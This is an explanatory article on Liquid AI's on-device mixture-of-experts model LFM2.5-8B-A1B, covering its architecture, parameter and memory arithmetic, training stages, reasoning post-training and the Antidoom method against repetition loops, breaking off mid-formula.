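# LFM2.5-8B-A1B: Liquid AI's on-device mixture-of-experts model of May 2026

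## What did Liquid AI release on 28 May 2026?

LFM2.5-8B-A1B is a language model small enough to run on a laptop or a recent smartphone. Liquid AI, a company in Cambridge, Massachusetts, released it on 28 May 2026 in two versions that anyone can download. The base model, which has the suffix "Base" in its name, is for developers who want to train it further. The reasoning model, called just LFM2.5-8B-A1B, follows instructions and works through a problem in writing before it answers. Both handle only text.

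According to Liquid AI's release post, *LFM2.5-8B-A1B*, the model is designed for fast, reliable tool calling on consumer hardware. It is meant to complete tasks by operating other software, such as a calendar or a file search, on a machine its user already owns.

### What the name means

"LFM" stands for Liquid Foundation Model, and "2.5" marks the family. "8B" is the total number of parameters in billions, and "A1B" is the number of active ones. Parameters are the numbers a model learns in training. For example, a formula that predicts a flat's rent as a fixed sum plus a price per square metre has two. LFM2.5-8B-A1B has 8.3 billion parameters and uses about 1.5 billion of them at each step. The name drops the decimals, so "A1B" understates the active count by about a third.

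The two counts differ because the model is a mixture of experts (MoE). It contains many parallel sub-networks, called experts, and a small router picks a few of them for each piece of text. Liquid AI's *LFM2 Technical Report* (2025) describes a router that picks 4 of 32 experts in the preceding model, and the new model keeps that design. To process the word "Paris", the model uses four experts and leaves the other 28 idle, and it may use a different four for the next word. A model that uses every parameter every time is called dense.

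A phone running the model has to hold all 8.3 billion parameters, including those of idle experts. *LFM2-8B-A1B*, Liquid AI's October 2025 post on the predecessor, states that storage grows with the total parameters and computation with the active ones.

Quantization makes that possible. Developers usually publish a model with 16 bits for each parameter. Quantization rounds each one to a coarser value that takes fewer bits, most often four, so that a number like 0.7312 moves to the nearest of 16 permitted values. Chen, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *MobileMoE*, a study by Meta researchers of MoE models on phones, calculate the memory for the parameters as

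memory in GB = (bits per parameter ÷ 8) × parameters in billions.

The weights of LFM2.5-8B-A1B take up 16.6 GB at 16 bits each and about 4.2 GB at four bits. Chen and colleagues estimate that one app can use roughly 5 GB of memory on a current smartphone. The four-bit model therefore fits, but leaves less than 1 GB for everything else the app must keep in memory.

### Tokens, training and tools

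A language model reads and writes text in tokens, which are often parts of words. A model might split "unhelpful" into "un" and "helpful". A model's vocabulary is the fixed list of tokens it can use. According to Liquid AI, the new model's tokens average 4.1 characters in English.

The context window is the largest number of tokens the model can handle at once, and the prompt and the output share it. A window of 128,000 tokens holds about 530,000 characters of English, roughly a full-length novel. If a user pastes in 120,000 tokens of documents, the model has 8,000 left for its reasoning and answer.

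Training has two broad phases. During pre-training, the model learns to predict the next token in an enormous body of text. For example, after "The capital of France is", it should give "Paris" a high probability. This phase produces the base model, which is good at continuing text but poor at following instructions. Given a question, it may well continue with more questions, because lists of questions are common in its training text. Post-training then teaches the model to follow instructions, reason and use tools.

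A reasoning model writes out its working, called a reasoning trace, before it answers. Asked for 17 × 24, it might write that 17 × 20 is 340, that 17 × 4 is 68 and that the sum is 408, and then answer "408". The trace tends to improve answers to problems with several steps, but each token of it takes time to generate and uses space in the context window.

Unsloth, which makes software for training and running models, hosts a copy of Liquid AI's model card, the fact sheet that comes with a download. The card includes an example of tool calling. The model first receives a description of one available tool, a function that looks up the status of a job candidate. A user then asks about candidate 12345, and the model writes a one-line request containing the function's name and the candidate's number. Other software runs the lookup and returns a record, which lists an interview scheduled for 20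 November 2023. The model uses the record to write a one-sentence answer for the user. The model never accesses the database itself, but the answer will be wrong if it chooses the wrong function, enters the wrong number or misreads the record.

Both versions have open weights, which means people can download the model's parameters (also called weights), run them on their own machines and train them further. Users of a closed model instead send their text to the owner's servers. Liquid AI invites people to deploy the model "without restrictions", but its card for a compressed version, *LFM2.5 8B A1B MLX 8bit* (2026), lists the LFM Open License v1.0, which limits free commercial use by larger companies.

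### Why run a model on a device?

The best models run in data centres, and no model that fits on a phone comes close. The most obvious reason people accept a weaker model is privacy, since medical notes or private email never leave the machine. A local model also works on a plane or in a cellar, and it costs nothing per token once someone owns the hardware. *EnerInfer* (2026), a paper on energy use in phones, adds that the delay is low and stable because no request has to travel to a server and back. This matters more in tool calling than in chat, because an assistant that consults a remote model ten times to finish one errand waits for ten round trips.

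Memory is the first limit, as the 5 GB figure suggests, and speed is another. Tummalapalli, Pal and colleagues explain in *LLM Inference at the Edge* (2026) that a model processes its prompt in parallel but generates its output one token at a time, and that the speed of generation depends mostly on how quickly the chip can fetch data from memory. A chip with high peak computing power can therefore still generate text slowly.

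Phones can also slow down as they heat up. Tummalapalli and colleagues had an iPhone 16 Pro write the same essay 20 times with a one-second pause between runs. They used Qwen 2.5 1.5B at four bits, a dense model with about as many parameters as LFM2.5-8B-A1B activates per token. The phone began at up to 40.5 tokens per second and ended at 23.7, a loss of 41.5%. A Samsung Galaxy S24 Ultra slowed by only about 15%, but from a much lower peak and with settings chosen to keep it cool. They tested one phone of each kind with one prompt, so the exact percentages may not carry over to other phones or models. The cause is general, however, because phones have no fans, and *EnerInfer* gives 42°C as the limit for the back of a phone. In its measurements, local use also drained the battery faster, drawing more than 138% of the power required to send the work to the cloud.

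Even the hot iPhone, at 24 tokens per second, generated text several times faster than people read. *EnerInfer* cites a study in which people read about 4.8 tokens per second. With a reasoning model, though, the user has to wait for the trace to finish before the answer starts. Liquid AI reports about 30 tokens per second for LFM2.5-8B-A1B on a phone, so a trace of 1,500 tokens would take 50 seconds.

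### Liquid AI

Ramin Hasani, Mathias Lechner, Alexander Amini and Daniela Rus founded Liquid AI in 2023 as a spin-off from MIT's Computer Science and Artificial Intelligence Laboratory; Amini's MIT page confirms the year. The company announced itself that December with $46.6 million in seed funding, according to Liquid AI's *A New Generation of AI Models from First Principles*. Its name comes from the founders' research on "liquid" neural networks, whose internal dynamics change with the input. The company released the first Liquid Foundation Models, with 1.3, 3.1 and 40.3 billion parameters, on 30 September 2024; SiliconANGLE's *Liquid AI debuts new LFM-based models* (2024) confirms the date. It did not release the weights, and wrote in *Liquid Foundation Models* that this would help it stay ahead of competitors. It reversed that policy in 2025, when *Introducing LFM2* announced a second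 generation with downloadable weights, aimed mainly at phones and laptops. These models were much smaller, with 0.35 to 1.2 billion parameters. LFM2-8B-A1B followed in October 2025 as the company's first mixture of experts for such devices. The LFM2.5 family continued to grow after May 2026 and ended that October with a 24-billion-parameter model, which Liquid AI's *LFM2.5-24B-A2B* (2026) introduces as the family's largest and last.

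### What changed from LFM2-8B-A1B

The May 2026 model is the October 2025 model taken further. Liquid AI called LFM2-8B-A1B an "early checkpoint", a snapshot of a model still in training, and said at the time that the training was going on. The size and the basic design stayed the same. Liquid AI lists these changes:

| | LFM2-8B-A1B (October 2025) | LFM2.5-8B-A1B (May 2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Total / active parameters | 8.3 billion / 1.5 billion | 8.3 billion / 1.5 billion |
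| Context window | 32,768 tokens | 128,000 tokens |
| Vocabulary | 65,536 tokens | 128,000 tokens |
| Pre-training text | 12 trillion tokens | 38 trillion tokens |
| Way of answering | directly | always after a reasoning trace |

The model card lists the new context window as 131,072 tokens, four times the old one; the figure in the release post seems to be rounded. The longer window helps with the switch to reasoning, because reasoning traces take up context.

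LFM2.5-8B-A1B was trained on an unusually large amount of text for a model of its size. Chen and colleagues give 9 trillion tokens for Meta's Llama 3.2 1B and 11 trillion for SmolLM2 1.7B, two dense models with parameter counts close to the 1.5 billion that LFM2.5-8B-A1B activates. A company that sells small models has good reason to train them on more text, because it pays for the extra pre-training once and the model becomes no larger or slower on the user's device.

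Reasoning is different because it takes extra compute on every question. Liquid AI argues that a model with few active parameters needs little compute for each token of the reasoning trace, so the gain in quality is worth the extra tokens. The new model has no direct mode, so users who want a quick reply to a simple question cannot turn reasoning off.

Liquid AI also reported large gains in test scores over the predecessor and credited them to "reasoning and scaled-up training". Because so much changed at once, comparing the two models' scores does not show how much of the gain came from the longer training and how much from letting the model think before it answers.

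### The claim about larger models

Liquid AI's boldest claim is that LFM2.5-8B-A1B is competitive with "much larger MoEs". Three models in its comparison store more than 20 billion parameters: OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b with 21 billion, Google's Gemma-4-26B-A4B with 26 billion and Alibaba's Qwen3-30B-A3B-Thinking-2507 with 30.5 billion. At four bits per parameter, these need between 10.5 and 15.3 GB. No phone app could hold them, and a laptop with 16 GB would struggle to run them. If a model that needs about 4 GB really were on par with them, many more people could run a model that capable on hardware they already have.

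Liquid AI's claim that the model is on par with models of 20 billion or more parameters remains to be tested, since the company chose the benchmarks and reported the scores itself. In the model card, Liquid AI limits the comparison to following instructions and to agentic tasks, in which a model uses tools to carry out a job over several steps. It also advises against using the model for heavy programming, or for questions that demand a lot of factual knowledge unless the model can look things up.

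## Why does an 8-billion-parameter model compute like a much smaller one?

For each token, LFM2.5-8B-A1B does about as much arithmetic as a dense model with 1.7 billion parameters. More than 90% of its parameters are in experts, and each token uses only one-eighth of the experts. The model also saves memory on long texts, because only six of its 24 layers attend to the whole context.

### One token's path

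The model first looks up the token in a table that has a row of 2,048 numbers for every entry in the vocabulary. This row, the token's vector, then passes through the model's 24 layers. Each layer first mixes in information from earlier tokens and then processes the token on its own in a feed-forward part. Both steps add their result to the vector. After the last layer, the model compares the vector with every row of the table to score each possible next token.

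Eighteen layers mix tokens with a gated short convolution, which covers the current token and the two before it. The other six use grouped-query attention, which covers everything in the context window. In "They walked along the river bank", a convolution can combine "bank" with "river" to determine which kind of bank it is. If "river" appears two pages earlier, only attention can connect it to "bank". In LFM2-8B-A1B, the attention layers are layers 3, 7, 11, 15, 19 and 22, and Liquid AI says the new model uses the same combination of blocks.

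### The gated short convolution

The *LFM2 Technical Report* defines the convolution block in four steps:

(B, C, h̃) = Linear(h)

y = B ⊙ h̃

z = Conv₃(y)

o = Linear_out(C ⊙ z)

Here h is the incoming vector, and ⊙ multiplies two vectors entry by entry. The first step multiplies h by a learned matrix and cuts the result into three vectors of 2,048 numbers: a candidate h̃ and two gates, B and C. The second step multiplies the candidate by B, so an entry of B near zero blocks the matching entry of the candidate. The convolution then adds up each entry's values at the current token and the two before it, with learned weights:

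z(t) = w₀ y(t) + w₁ y(t−1) + w₂ y(t−2)

Each of the 2,048 entries has its own three weights. Finally, the gate C scales the sums, and a second matrix mixes the entries.

This example uses invented numbers for a single entry and the tokens "the", "river" and "bank". The candidate values are 4, 3 and 2, and multiplying them by B values of 0, 1 and 1 gives gated values of 0, 3 and 2. With weights of 0.5 for the current token, 0.4 for the one before and 0.1 for the one before that, the sum at "bank" is 0.5 × 2 + 0.4 × 3 + 0.1 × 0 = 2.2. "The" adds nothing to the sum because its B value is 0. If C is 0.5, multiplying the sum by C gives 1.1. The three weights are the same for every text, but the gates depend on the tokens, so the block can use a neighbour in one sentence and ignore it in another.

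The block's cache takes very little memory because processing the next token requires only the last few gated vectors. Hugging Face's *Lfm2Moe* documentation gives a cache length of three, which comes to about 0.2 MB for all 18 blocks at 16 bits per number, however long the text is.

The drawback of the convolution blocks is their short range. Each reaches only two tokens back, so 18 in a row can carry information across at most 36 tokens, or about 150 characters of English.

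### Attention

An attention layer computes three further vectors for each token: a query, which represents what the token is looking for, a key, which represents what it can be found by, and a value, which holds the content to pass on. Qiao, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking the Role of Efficient Attention in Hybrid Architectures*, write the output at position t as

output(t) = Σ softmax(q(t) · k(s) / √d) v(s), summed over all positions s up to t,

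where d is the length of the query, 64 in this model. The layer multiplies the current token's query with the key of every token so far, and a large product means a good match. Softmax turns the products into positive weights that add up to 1, and the output is the weighted average of the values. With three tokens and scores of 3, 1 and 0, the weights would be about 84%, 11% and 4%.

Suppose a contract names the landlord on its first page and the user asks for the name 40 pages later. If the query matches the name's key, the name gets most of the attention weight, even with thousands of tokens in between.

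Each attention layer does this in 32 parallel heads, which have their own queries and can select different information. Every new token needs the keys and values of all earlier tokens, so the model stores them in a cache that grows with the text. Grouped-query attention shrinks this cache by dividing the 32 heads into eight groups of four, with each group sharing one set of keys and values. Standard multi-head attention gives every head its own set, while multi-query attention uses one set for all heads.

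The size of the cache follows from these settings. At 16 bits, or two bytes, per number, each token takes up

6 layers × 2 (key and value) × 8 groups × 64 numbers × 2 bytes = 12,288 bytes.

A full window of 128,000 tokens therefore needs a cache of about 1.46 GiB (a GiB is about 7% more than a GB). The cache would need 5.9 GiB if all 24 layers used attention, and 23.4 GiB if the keys and values also weren't shared. On a phone, the four-bit weights leave an app less than 1 GB, so it can't use the full window unless the software also compresses the cache.

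### Why keep any attention at all?

Many designers have tried to replace attention with linear layers, a family that includes linear attention and state-space models such as Mamba-2. These layers compress all earlier text into a memory of fixed size, so the computation per token stays the same however long the text gets. They do well on common benchmarks but are bad at retrieving specific details from earlier text.

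In *Physics of Language Models*, Allen-Zhu (2026) measured this on models of 1.3 to 8 billion parameters, trained from scratch on the same data. The test scatters five sentences giving people's birth years through unrelated Wikipedia text, and the model then has to recall one of the years. Without the Wikipedia text, every model was nearly perfect. With 500 tokens of Wikipedia text, models with attention in every layer still scored at least 99.5%, while the linear models scored between 72% and 98%. With 2,000 tokens, no linear model scored above 73.3%, while the 8-billion-parameter attention models stayed above 97%.

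A few attention heads seem to be enough to fix the problem. In *Some Attention is All You Need for Retrieval*, Michalak and Abreu (2025) switched off the attention in three trained hybrid models, which combine attention with linear layers. The models' accuracy at finding a sentence planted in a long text fell to 0%. With about 15% of the heads switched on, it was nearly perfect. In *Retrieval-Aware Distillation for Transformer-SSM Hybrids* (2026), a converted model with no attention scored 13.2% on looking up values by their keys, and one with ten attention heads kept scored 99%.

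None of these experiments used an LFM model, but I see no way for LFM2.5-8B-A1B to escape the conclusion.

The model's convolutions reach 36 tokens back, so information from further away has to come through its six attention layers. A linear-attention layer, by contrast, keeps at least a summary of everything before it.

A developer with the username visible-cx, who adapted Liquid AI's model for Apple computers, ran one small direct test. They hid three facts in filler text, and the model found all three at about 8,000 and 15,000 tokens. This is weak evidence, because 15,000 tokens is only a ninth of the context window and planted facts are easy to spot. In a similar test with 500 tokens of text, Allen-Zhu's linear models also scored above 99%, although they struggled with the birth years.

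### The experts

After the mixing step, the token's vector goes through the layer's feed-forward part, which uses a design called SwiGLU. Two matrices each expand the vector to a greater width. The layer applies a smooth nonlinear function to one result and multiplies it by the other, and a third matrix shrinks the product back to 2,048 numbers.

In the first two layers, every token uses the same feed-forward network, which is 7,168 numbers wide. Liquid AI left these layers dense "for stability purposes". Each of the other 22 layers has 32 experts, which are also SwiGLU networks but only 1,792 wide, and each token uses four of them. Four times 1,792 is 7,168, so a token gets the same amount of feed-forward computation in every layer, even though the later layers each have eight times as many feed-forward weights as the first two.

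The router selects which four experts to use. It computes a score for each expert and uses a sigmoid function to map it to between 0 and 1. It then takes the four highest scores and divides each by their sum, giving shares that add up to 1. The layer's output is the sum of the four experts' outputs, weighted by these shares. If the highest scores are 0.9, 0.8, 0.6 and 0.5, the shares are about 32%, 29%, 21% and 18%.

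Without correction, a router tends to send most tokens to a few experts, which then learn faster and receive even more tokens, while others stay nearly untrained. To prevent this, the router adds a bias to each expert's score when it picks the four. During training, the bias rises for experts that get too few tokens and falls for those that get too many. In the example, a fifth expert with a score of 0.45 and a bias of 0.1 would displace the one with 0.5. The bias affects only which experts are picked, so the fifth expert's share would still depend on its score of 0.45.

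Smaller experts allow more combinations. A layer that uses four of its 32 experts at a time can combine them in 35,960 ways. Eight experts, each four times as large and used one at a time, would need the same memory and computation but offer only eight choices. Liquid AI reports a "strong quality boost" over coarser divisions but gives no numbers. It also suggests that experts specialise in areas such as code or reasoning, but gives no evidence of this.

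The saving also depends on the software. Developers at the Core AI model zoo, a community project that converts models for Apple chips, found that their first version of Liquid AI's model fetched all 32 experts from memory for every token. When they changed it to fetch only the chosen four, its speed on an M4 Max rose from 39 to 140 tokens per second.

### Counting the parameters

The *LFM2 Technical Report* gives the widths needed to calculate how many parameters each part of the model has. Each expert has three matrices of 2,048 × 1,792 numbers, or 11.0 million parameters. A dense feed-forward part has 44.0 million, a convolution block 16.8 million and an attention block 10.5 million. The totals below are calculated from these widths and the new vocabulary size, and are not Liquid AI's figures.

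| Part | Stored (millions) | Used per token (millions) |
|---|---|---|
| 18 convolution blocks | 302 | 302 |
| 6 attention blocks | 63 | 63 |
| 2 dense feed-forward parts | 88 | 88 |
| 22 layers of 32 experts | 7,751 | 969 |
| Routers and normalisation | 2 | 2 |
| Token table (128,000 rows) | 262 | 262 |
| **Total** | **8,468** | **1,686** |

With the old vocabulary of 65,536 tokens, the same calculation gives 8.34 billion total parameters and 1.56 billion active ones, close to the 8.3 and 1.5 billion that Liquid AI quotes. The larger vocabulary adds 128 million to both, bringing the total to 8.47 billion and the active count to 1.69 billion. Liquid AI's documentation still lists 1.5 billion active parameters, about 11% below the calculated figure. Together AI, which hosts the model, lists a total of 8.5 billion.

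The token table counts as active because the model uses all of it to score the next token. vLLM's *lfm2 moe* documentation shows that the input and output share one table, so it counts only once. When the model reads a prompt, it needs scores only after the last token, so each earlier token uses about 1.42 billion parameters.

The comparison with a 1.7-billion-parameter model covers only the work done with parameters. Attention also compares each new token with all earlier ones, which takes about 24,600 multiplications per earlier token across the six layers. At around 69,000 tokens of context, this takes as much arithmetic as all the active parameters, and at the full window almost twice as much. If all 24 layers used attention, the amounts of arithmetic would be equal at about 17,000 tokens.

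### How Liquid AI chose the design

Liquid AI chose this layout through what it calls a hardware-in-the-loop search, in which it ran candidate designs on real devices instead of estimating their speed. According to the *LFM2 Technical Report*, the devices were a Samsung Galaxy S24 Ultra and a laptop chip, the AMD Ryzen HX 370. The team dropped candidates that took too long to start or continue an answer, or that needed too much memory. It also trained candidates on a reference dataset and scored them on more than 50 internal evaluations, including tests of knowledge, mathematics, tool use and long texts. It kept a design unless another was at least as good on quality, speed and memory, and better on at least one of the three.

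In STAR, an earlier project, Liquid AI judged a design's quality by how well it predicted text and its efficiency by its cache size. The company found that these proxies did not reliably predict benchmark scores or real speed and memory use. It now considers measuring those directly more important than the choice of search method.

The candidates included linear attention, several state-space models and the founders' liquid networks, but the search repeatedly picked only short convolutions and a few attention layers. LFM2.5-8B-A1B therefore has no liquid layers in the original sense, although the report names liquid networks as an inspiration. Adding linear-attention or state-space parts did not raise the overall score and usually made the model slower or larger. Mathias Lechner adds in *Flipping the Script* that removing the convolutions significantly lowered scores on some evaluations,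 while adding attention layers slowed the model without meaningful gain.

Liquid AI has not published the search data, so outsiders cannot see how close the rejected designs came. An unchanged average could also hide a loss in one skill offset by a gain in another. The search measured memory at 4,000 and 32,000 tokens, while the new model's context window is 128,000 tokens.

### What other designers found

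Independent work supports part of Liquid AI's argument. Most modern linear layers contain a short convolution, which seems to account for much of their performance. When Allen-Zhu (2025) removed it from Mamba-2 in *Physics of Language Models*, the model's performance fell to that of a much simpler form of linear attention. *Dynamic Short Convolutions Improve Transformers* (2026) reports that Mamba-2 and Gated DeltaNet, a more elaborate linear layer, both predicted text worse without their convolutions.

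The larger 2026 experiments support the same conclusion. Without extra convolutions, Gated DeltaNet beat simple linear attention by up to 1.1 points on an average of 13 benchmarks. When Allen-Zhu added short convolutions throughout both models, the difference shrank to 0.3 points or less. Gated DeltaNet's more complex design may have helped mostly by mixing neighbouring tokens, which the convolutions also do. These models had no attention, so the result does not settle whether linear layers add anything to a model that already has both convolutions and attention.

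Other teams think the choice of non-attention layer matters. Alibaba's Qwen3-Next uses attention in every fourth layer, the same proportion as LFM2.5-8B-A1B, but fills the rest with a recurrent layer called Gated DeltaNet. Results from two 2026 papers suggest that the choice does make a difference. In *Gated DeltaNet-2*, an improved version of that layer raised a hybrid's average on language and common-sense tests from 52.25 to 53.97. In *M²RNN*, a hybrid with a more powerful recurrent layer only matched a Gated DeltaNet hybrid at 410 million parameters, but beat it by 1.5 points in a 7-billion-parameter mixture of experts.

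Qiao and colleagues offer a possible reconciliation. They trained small hybrids that differed only in their efficient layers, and found large differences in long-text ability early in training that mostly disappeared later. Long-range lookup depended on the attention layers in all of the hybrids. Those whose efficient layers covered 2,048 tokens learned it more slowly than those with narrow windows, apparently because the wide window already covered most of what the model needed. By that logic, a convolution three tokens wide should lead the attention layers to learn lookup early, but Qiao and colleagues did not test one, and their main comparison used models of at most 217 million parameters.

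Liquid AI's claim against linear layers also applies only to designs with the same speed and memory limits on a phone or laptop, where an extra layer has to be useful enough to justify the time it takes. The *Mellum2 Technical Report* (2026) describes the same problem in developing a coding model. The team found Gated DeltaNet hybrids attractive for long texts and many simultaneous users, but much slower than plain attention for one user with a short prompt. The team blamed immature software rather than the design, and plans to try again. If the software improves, a new search on the same phone could give a different result.

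## How was it trained to reason?

Liquid AI continued the pre-training of LFM2-8B-A1B, then used worked examples, preference training and reinforcement learning (RL) to teach the model to reason. The company has said fairly precisely how much text it used, but has only outlined how the model learned to reason. It has published much more about doom loops, in which a model repeats the same passage until it reaches its length limit, and has released the code for its fix.

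### The 38 trillion tokens

Smith, Dakhran and colleagues (2026), in *In-Place Tokenizer Expansion for Pre-trained LLMs*, a Liquid AI paper about the new vocabulary, give the amount of text for each stage:

| Stage | Tokens (trillions) | Length of each training text (tokens) |
|---|---|---|
| Pre-training of LFM2-8B-A1B | 12 | 4,096 |
| Continued with the old vocabulary | 23 | 4,096 |
| Continued with the new vocabulary | 0.4 | 4,096 |
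| Mid-training | 2 | 32,000 |
| Mid-training on long texts | 0.4 | 128,000 |
| **Total** | **37.8** | |

The total rounds to the 38 trillion on the model card. It excludes 600 billion tokens that trained only the embedding-table rows for new vocabulary entries. It also seems to exclude the trillion tokens of longer text that Liquid AI used to finish LFM2-8B-A1B in 2025, so the continuation probably started from a checkpoint saved before that stage.

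This is far more text than in the classic advice from the 2022 Chinchilla study, which found that about 20 tokens per parameter make the best use of a fixed amount of training compute. LFM2.5-8B-A1B received more than 4,500 per stored parameter. Labonne (2026), in *Everything I Learned Training Frontier Small Models*, a talk by Liquid AI's head of pre-training, reports that small models keep improving well past the Chinchilla point. Liquid AI trained a model of only 350 million parameters on 28 trillion tokens, and even that is too few under newer scaling laws Labonne cites, which also count the compute needed to run a model after training. His own evidence is weaker because the two finished models he compares also differ in their post-training.

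Mid-training is a stage at the end of pre-training that uses better text and progressively smaller updates. For LFM2.5-8B-A1B, the 2-trillion-token part concentrated on reasoning, mathematics, tool use and longer documents, so the model probably began learning to reason during this stage. Liquid AI had found in earlier experiments that reasoning traces in mid-training help a model pick up the habit of reasoning before it answers.

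The company has not described the text itself, but the *LFM2 Technical Report* gives the mixture for LFM2-8B-A1B as 60% English, 25% other languages and 15% code. That model also learned from a teacher, an older Liquid AI model called LFM1-7B. Ordinary pre-training shows a model only which token came next. A teacher provides more information by giving probabilities for several possible tokens. After "The capital of France is", it might give 90% to "Paris", 4% to "the" and 2% to "a". Liquid AI kept only the teacher's 32 most likely tokens to save storage, and trained the new model to match both their total probability and how the teacher divided it among them. Liquid AI has not said whether it used a teacher or the same mixture for the other 26 trillion tokens.

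### Extending the context window

Attention by itself ignores word order. A key ten tokens back would get the same score as an identical key 10,000 tokens back. The model's six attention layers therefore use rotary position embedding (RoPE), which divides each query and key of 64 numbers into 32 pairs and rotates each pair by an angle that depends on the token's position:

angle of pair i at position t = t × θ^(−2i/64), for i from 0 to 31.

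θ is called the base. When the layer multiplies a query by a key, only the difference between their angles matters, so the score reflects the distance between the two tokens. Pair 0 turns by one radian per token, and each later pair turns more slowly than the one before.

Problems arise when a text is longer than any in training. Suppose one pair takes 40,000 tokens to make a full turn. In texts of 32,768 tokens, it turns at most 295°. Over 128,000 tokens it would turn 3.2 times, and a token 45,000 places back would have the same angle for this pair as one 5,000 places back. Raising the base slows the pair down. If a full turn takes 160,000 tokens, the pair turns only 288° over 128,000 tokens, which is within the range covered in training. Pair 0 turns at the same speed whatever the base is, so nearby tokens remain easy to tell apart.

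According to the formula, slowing the last pair to a quarter of its speed requires multiplying the base by about 4.2, and slowing faster pairs by the same factor requires a larger increase. The release post doesn't give the value Liquid AI chose. The new base changes most of the angles the model had learned to use, which is one reason for the final 400 billion tokens of training on long documents and long trajectories, which are records of an agent's work over many steps. The 18 convolution layers needed no such change because they process only three tokens at a time.

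The configuration that Liquid AI ships with the model sets the limit at 128,000 tokens, so the release post's figure may be exact rather than a rounding of the model card's 131,072. The lower number is safer for developers to plan with.

### From worked examples to reinforcement learning

Liquid AI's 2025 post-training recipe did not use reinforcement learning (RL). It began with supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns to reproduce the answers in example conversations. LFM2-8B-A1B trained on 9.24 million conversations, about a quarter of them mathematical. Liquid AI ordered them from easy to hard based on how many of 12 other language models solved each question, and trained another model to predict this difficulty from the question.

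Preference alignment came next. The model wrote five answers to each of about a million prompts, and a jury of language models scored them. The best answer became the "chosen" one and the worst the "rejected" one, and about 700,000 conversations survived the filtering. Liquid AI trained on these pairs with variants of direct preference optimization (DPO). In its basic length-normalised form, the loss is

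loss = −log σ( r(chosen) / |chosen| − r(rejected) / |rejected| ), where r(y) = β log( π(y) / π_ref(y) ).

Here π(y) is the probability that the model being trained assigns to answer y, π_ref(y) is the probability from a frozen copy of the model, |y| is the answer's length in tokens, β is a constant, and σ is the sigmoid function. The loss falls when the chosen answer becomes more likely relative to the rejected one. Without the division by length, a long answer would affect the loss more just because it has more tokens. Finally, Liquid AI merged several fine-tuned versions by combining their parameters.

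Liquid AI added reinforcement learning (RL) to the training of the LFM2.5 family and describes it best in *LFM2.5-1.2B-Thinking* (January 2026), which covers a smaller model. The company first fine-tuned that model on synthetic reasoning traces, which made it write a trace reliably. RL then rewarded results, with a rule checking the final answer on mathematics problems and another model scoring responses to open-ended tasks.

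The method resembles GRPO, a widely used algorithm that compares several answers to the same prompt. If three of eight attempts are correct and each correct one earns a reward of 1, the average is 0.375. Training then makes each correct attempt more likely, with a weight of 0.625, and each wrong one less likely, with a weight of −0.375. If all eight fail, their rewards are the same, so the software drops the prompt. A small model therefore has to solve a task at least occasionally before RL can help. If an RL run stalls, Labonne recommends adding similar examples to the supervised stage and trying again.

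Liquid AI first trained the 1.2-billion-parameter model to follow instructions. It then trained separate versions for reasoning, mathematics and tool use, and merged them repeatedly. If a round of tool training made the model worse at mathematics, for instance, the team merged the result with an earlier checkpoint that was good at mathematics. The final model's lineage includes 25 checkpoints.

It is uncertain how closely LFM2.5-8B-A1B followed this recipe. Smith and colleagues write that its mid-training and post-training followed the LFM2.5 pipeline, and the release post mentions "large-scale reinforcement learning", including a stage meant to reduce invented facts. People outside the company can't reproduce the model because Liquid AI has not disclosed the fine-tuning data, where the reasoning traces came from, how many tasks the RL covered, most of the rewards, or how much computation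 training used. A common rule of thumb, six operations per active parameter per token, gives an estimate of about 3.4 × 10²³ operations for the 38 trillion tokens.

### Why reasoning models get stuck

A model adding up a long list might write "Wait, let me check the sum again." It checks without settling on a total, writes the sentence again, and after a few rounds writes only that sentence, so the user never gets an answer. At 30 tokens per second, the model would take 71 minutes to fill a window of 128,000 tokens, unless the software stops it earlier.

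According to Labonne, the risk of looping is greatest when a very small model reasons about a problem that is too hard for it. He reports that Qwen3.5-0.8B, an Alibaba model a tenth the size of Liquid AI's, looped on more than half of difficult tasks in reasoning mode. *When Can One Neuron Fix Repetition Loops in LLMs?* (2026), an independent study, also found that loops occurred mainly with reasoning on. It ran eight prompts on each model, eight times each with reasoning on and off.

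Liquid AI's *Reducing Doom Loops with Final Token Preference Optimization* (July 2026) attributes doom loops to three causes that work together. One is that training leaves some tokens too likely in general. When no next token clearly stands out, the model tends to produce one of these, and many of them restart the same line of thought. In an early checkpoint of LFM2.5-2.6B, a smaller relative of the 8B model, the most common first tokens of a loop were "the" (11.4%), "So" (4.5%), "Alternatively" (3.2%), "Wait" (2.6%) and "But" (2.5%). Banning such tokens outright would do harm, because a "Wait" can also introduce a check that finds a mistake.

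A language model also tends to continue patterns in its context, so each round of a loop makes the next one more likely. If each token in a ten-token sentence has a 90% chance of matching the previous round, the whole sentence has a 35% chance of repeating. That rises to 90% at 99% per token, and to 99% at 99.9% per token. Liquid AI cites work on circular reasoning by Duan and colleagues, which found that models get stuck on an idea before they start repeating the words.

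Low-temperature sampling then makes the loop harder to escape. Temperature controls how random the choice of the next token is. The software divides each token's raw score by the temperature before computing the probabilities. Two tokens with probabilities of 60% and 40% at a temperature of 1 have about 88% and 12% at 0.2, and at zero the software always picks the likelier one. People usually run reasoning models at low temperatures to keep the traces stable. Raising the temperature helps only early in a loop, because once the looping token's probability is close to 100%, little is left for any other token. Liquid AI still saw considerable looping at a temperature of 0.67.

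The usual remedy for repetition loops is a repetition penalty, which lowers the scores of tokens that have already appeared. It also penalizes useful repetition, such as a variable name in a calculation, and Liquid AI calls it a "band-aid" that can make answers worse. In *When Do Repetition Loops Lock?* (2026), one baseline with a penalty of 1.05 still produced 13 loops that ran to the output limit. A frequency penalty, which grows each time a token recurs, eventually broke the loops, but Qwen3-8B could still get stuck for a while as late as the 86th repetition.

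### Antidoom

Liquid AI's own remedy, Antidoom, changes the model instead of the sampling. It tries to find the token that starts a loop and make the model more likely to choose other tokens at that point.

The software has the model answer hard prompts at low temperature and searches the answers for loops. A passage counts as a loop if it repeats at least four times, over at least 60 characters. The software then goes back to the first token of the first repeat. In the sum example, the first "Wait, let me check the sum again" is harmless, so the target is the "Wait" that begins the second one. The software lists the model's most likely alternatives to "Wait" at this position, removes fragments and punctuation, and keeps up to 20 tokens. These might include "Therefore" and "Adding".

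Each training example consists of a rejected token, the text before it and the acceptable alternatives. Liquid AI also evens out how often each token appears in the examples. Otherwise a few rejected tokens, such as "Wait", "So" and "the", would dominate, and suppressing them too strongly makes the model reason worse.

The training method is Final Token Preference Optimization (FTPO). Paech, Roush and colleagues (2025), in *Antislop*, introduced it to rid models of stock phrases. One model they tested used the name "Elara" in stories about 85,000 times as often as human writers do. FTPO works on logits, the raw scores that softmax turns into probabilities. For each acceptable token c and the rejected token r, it computes

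w × softplus( m − (y[c] − y[r]) ),

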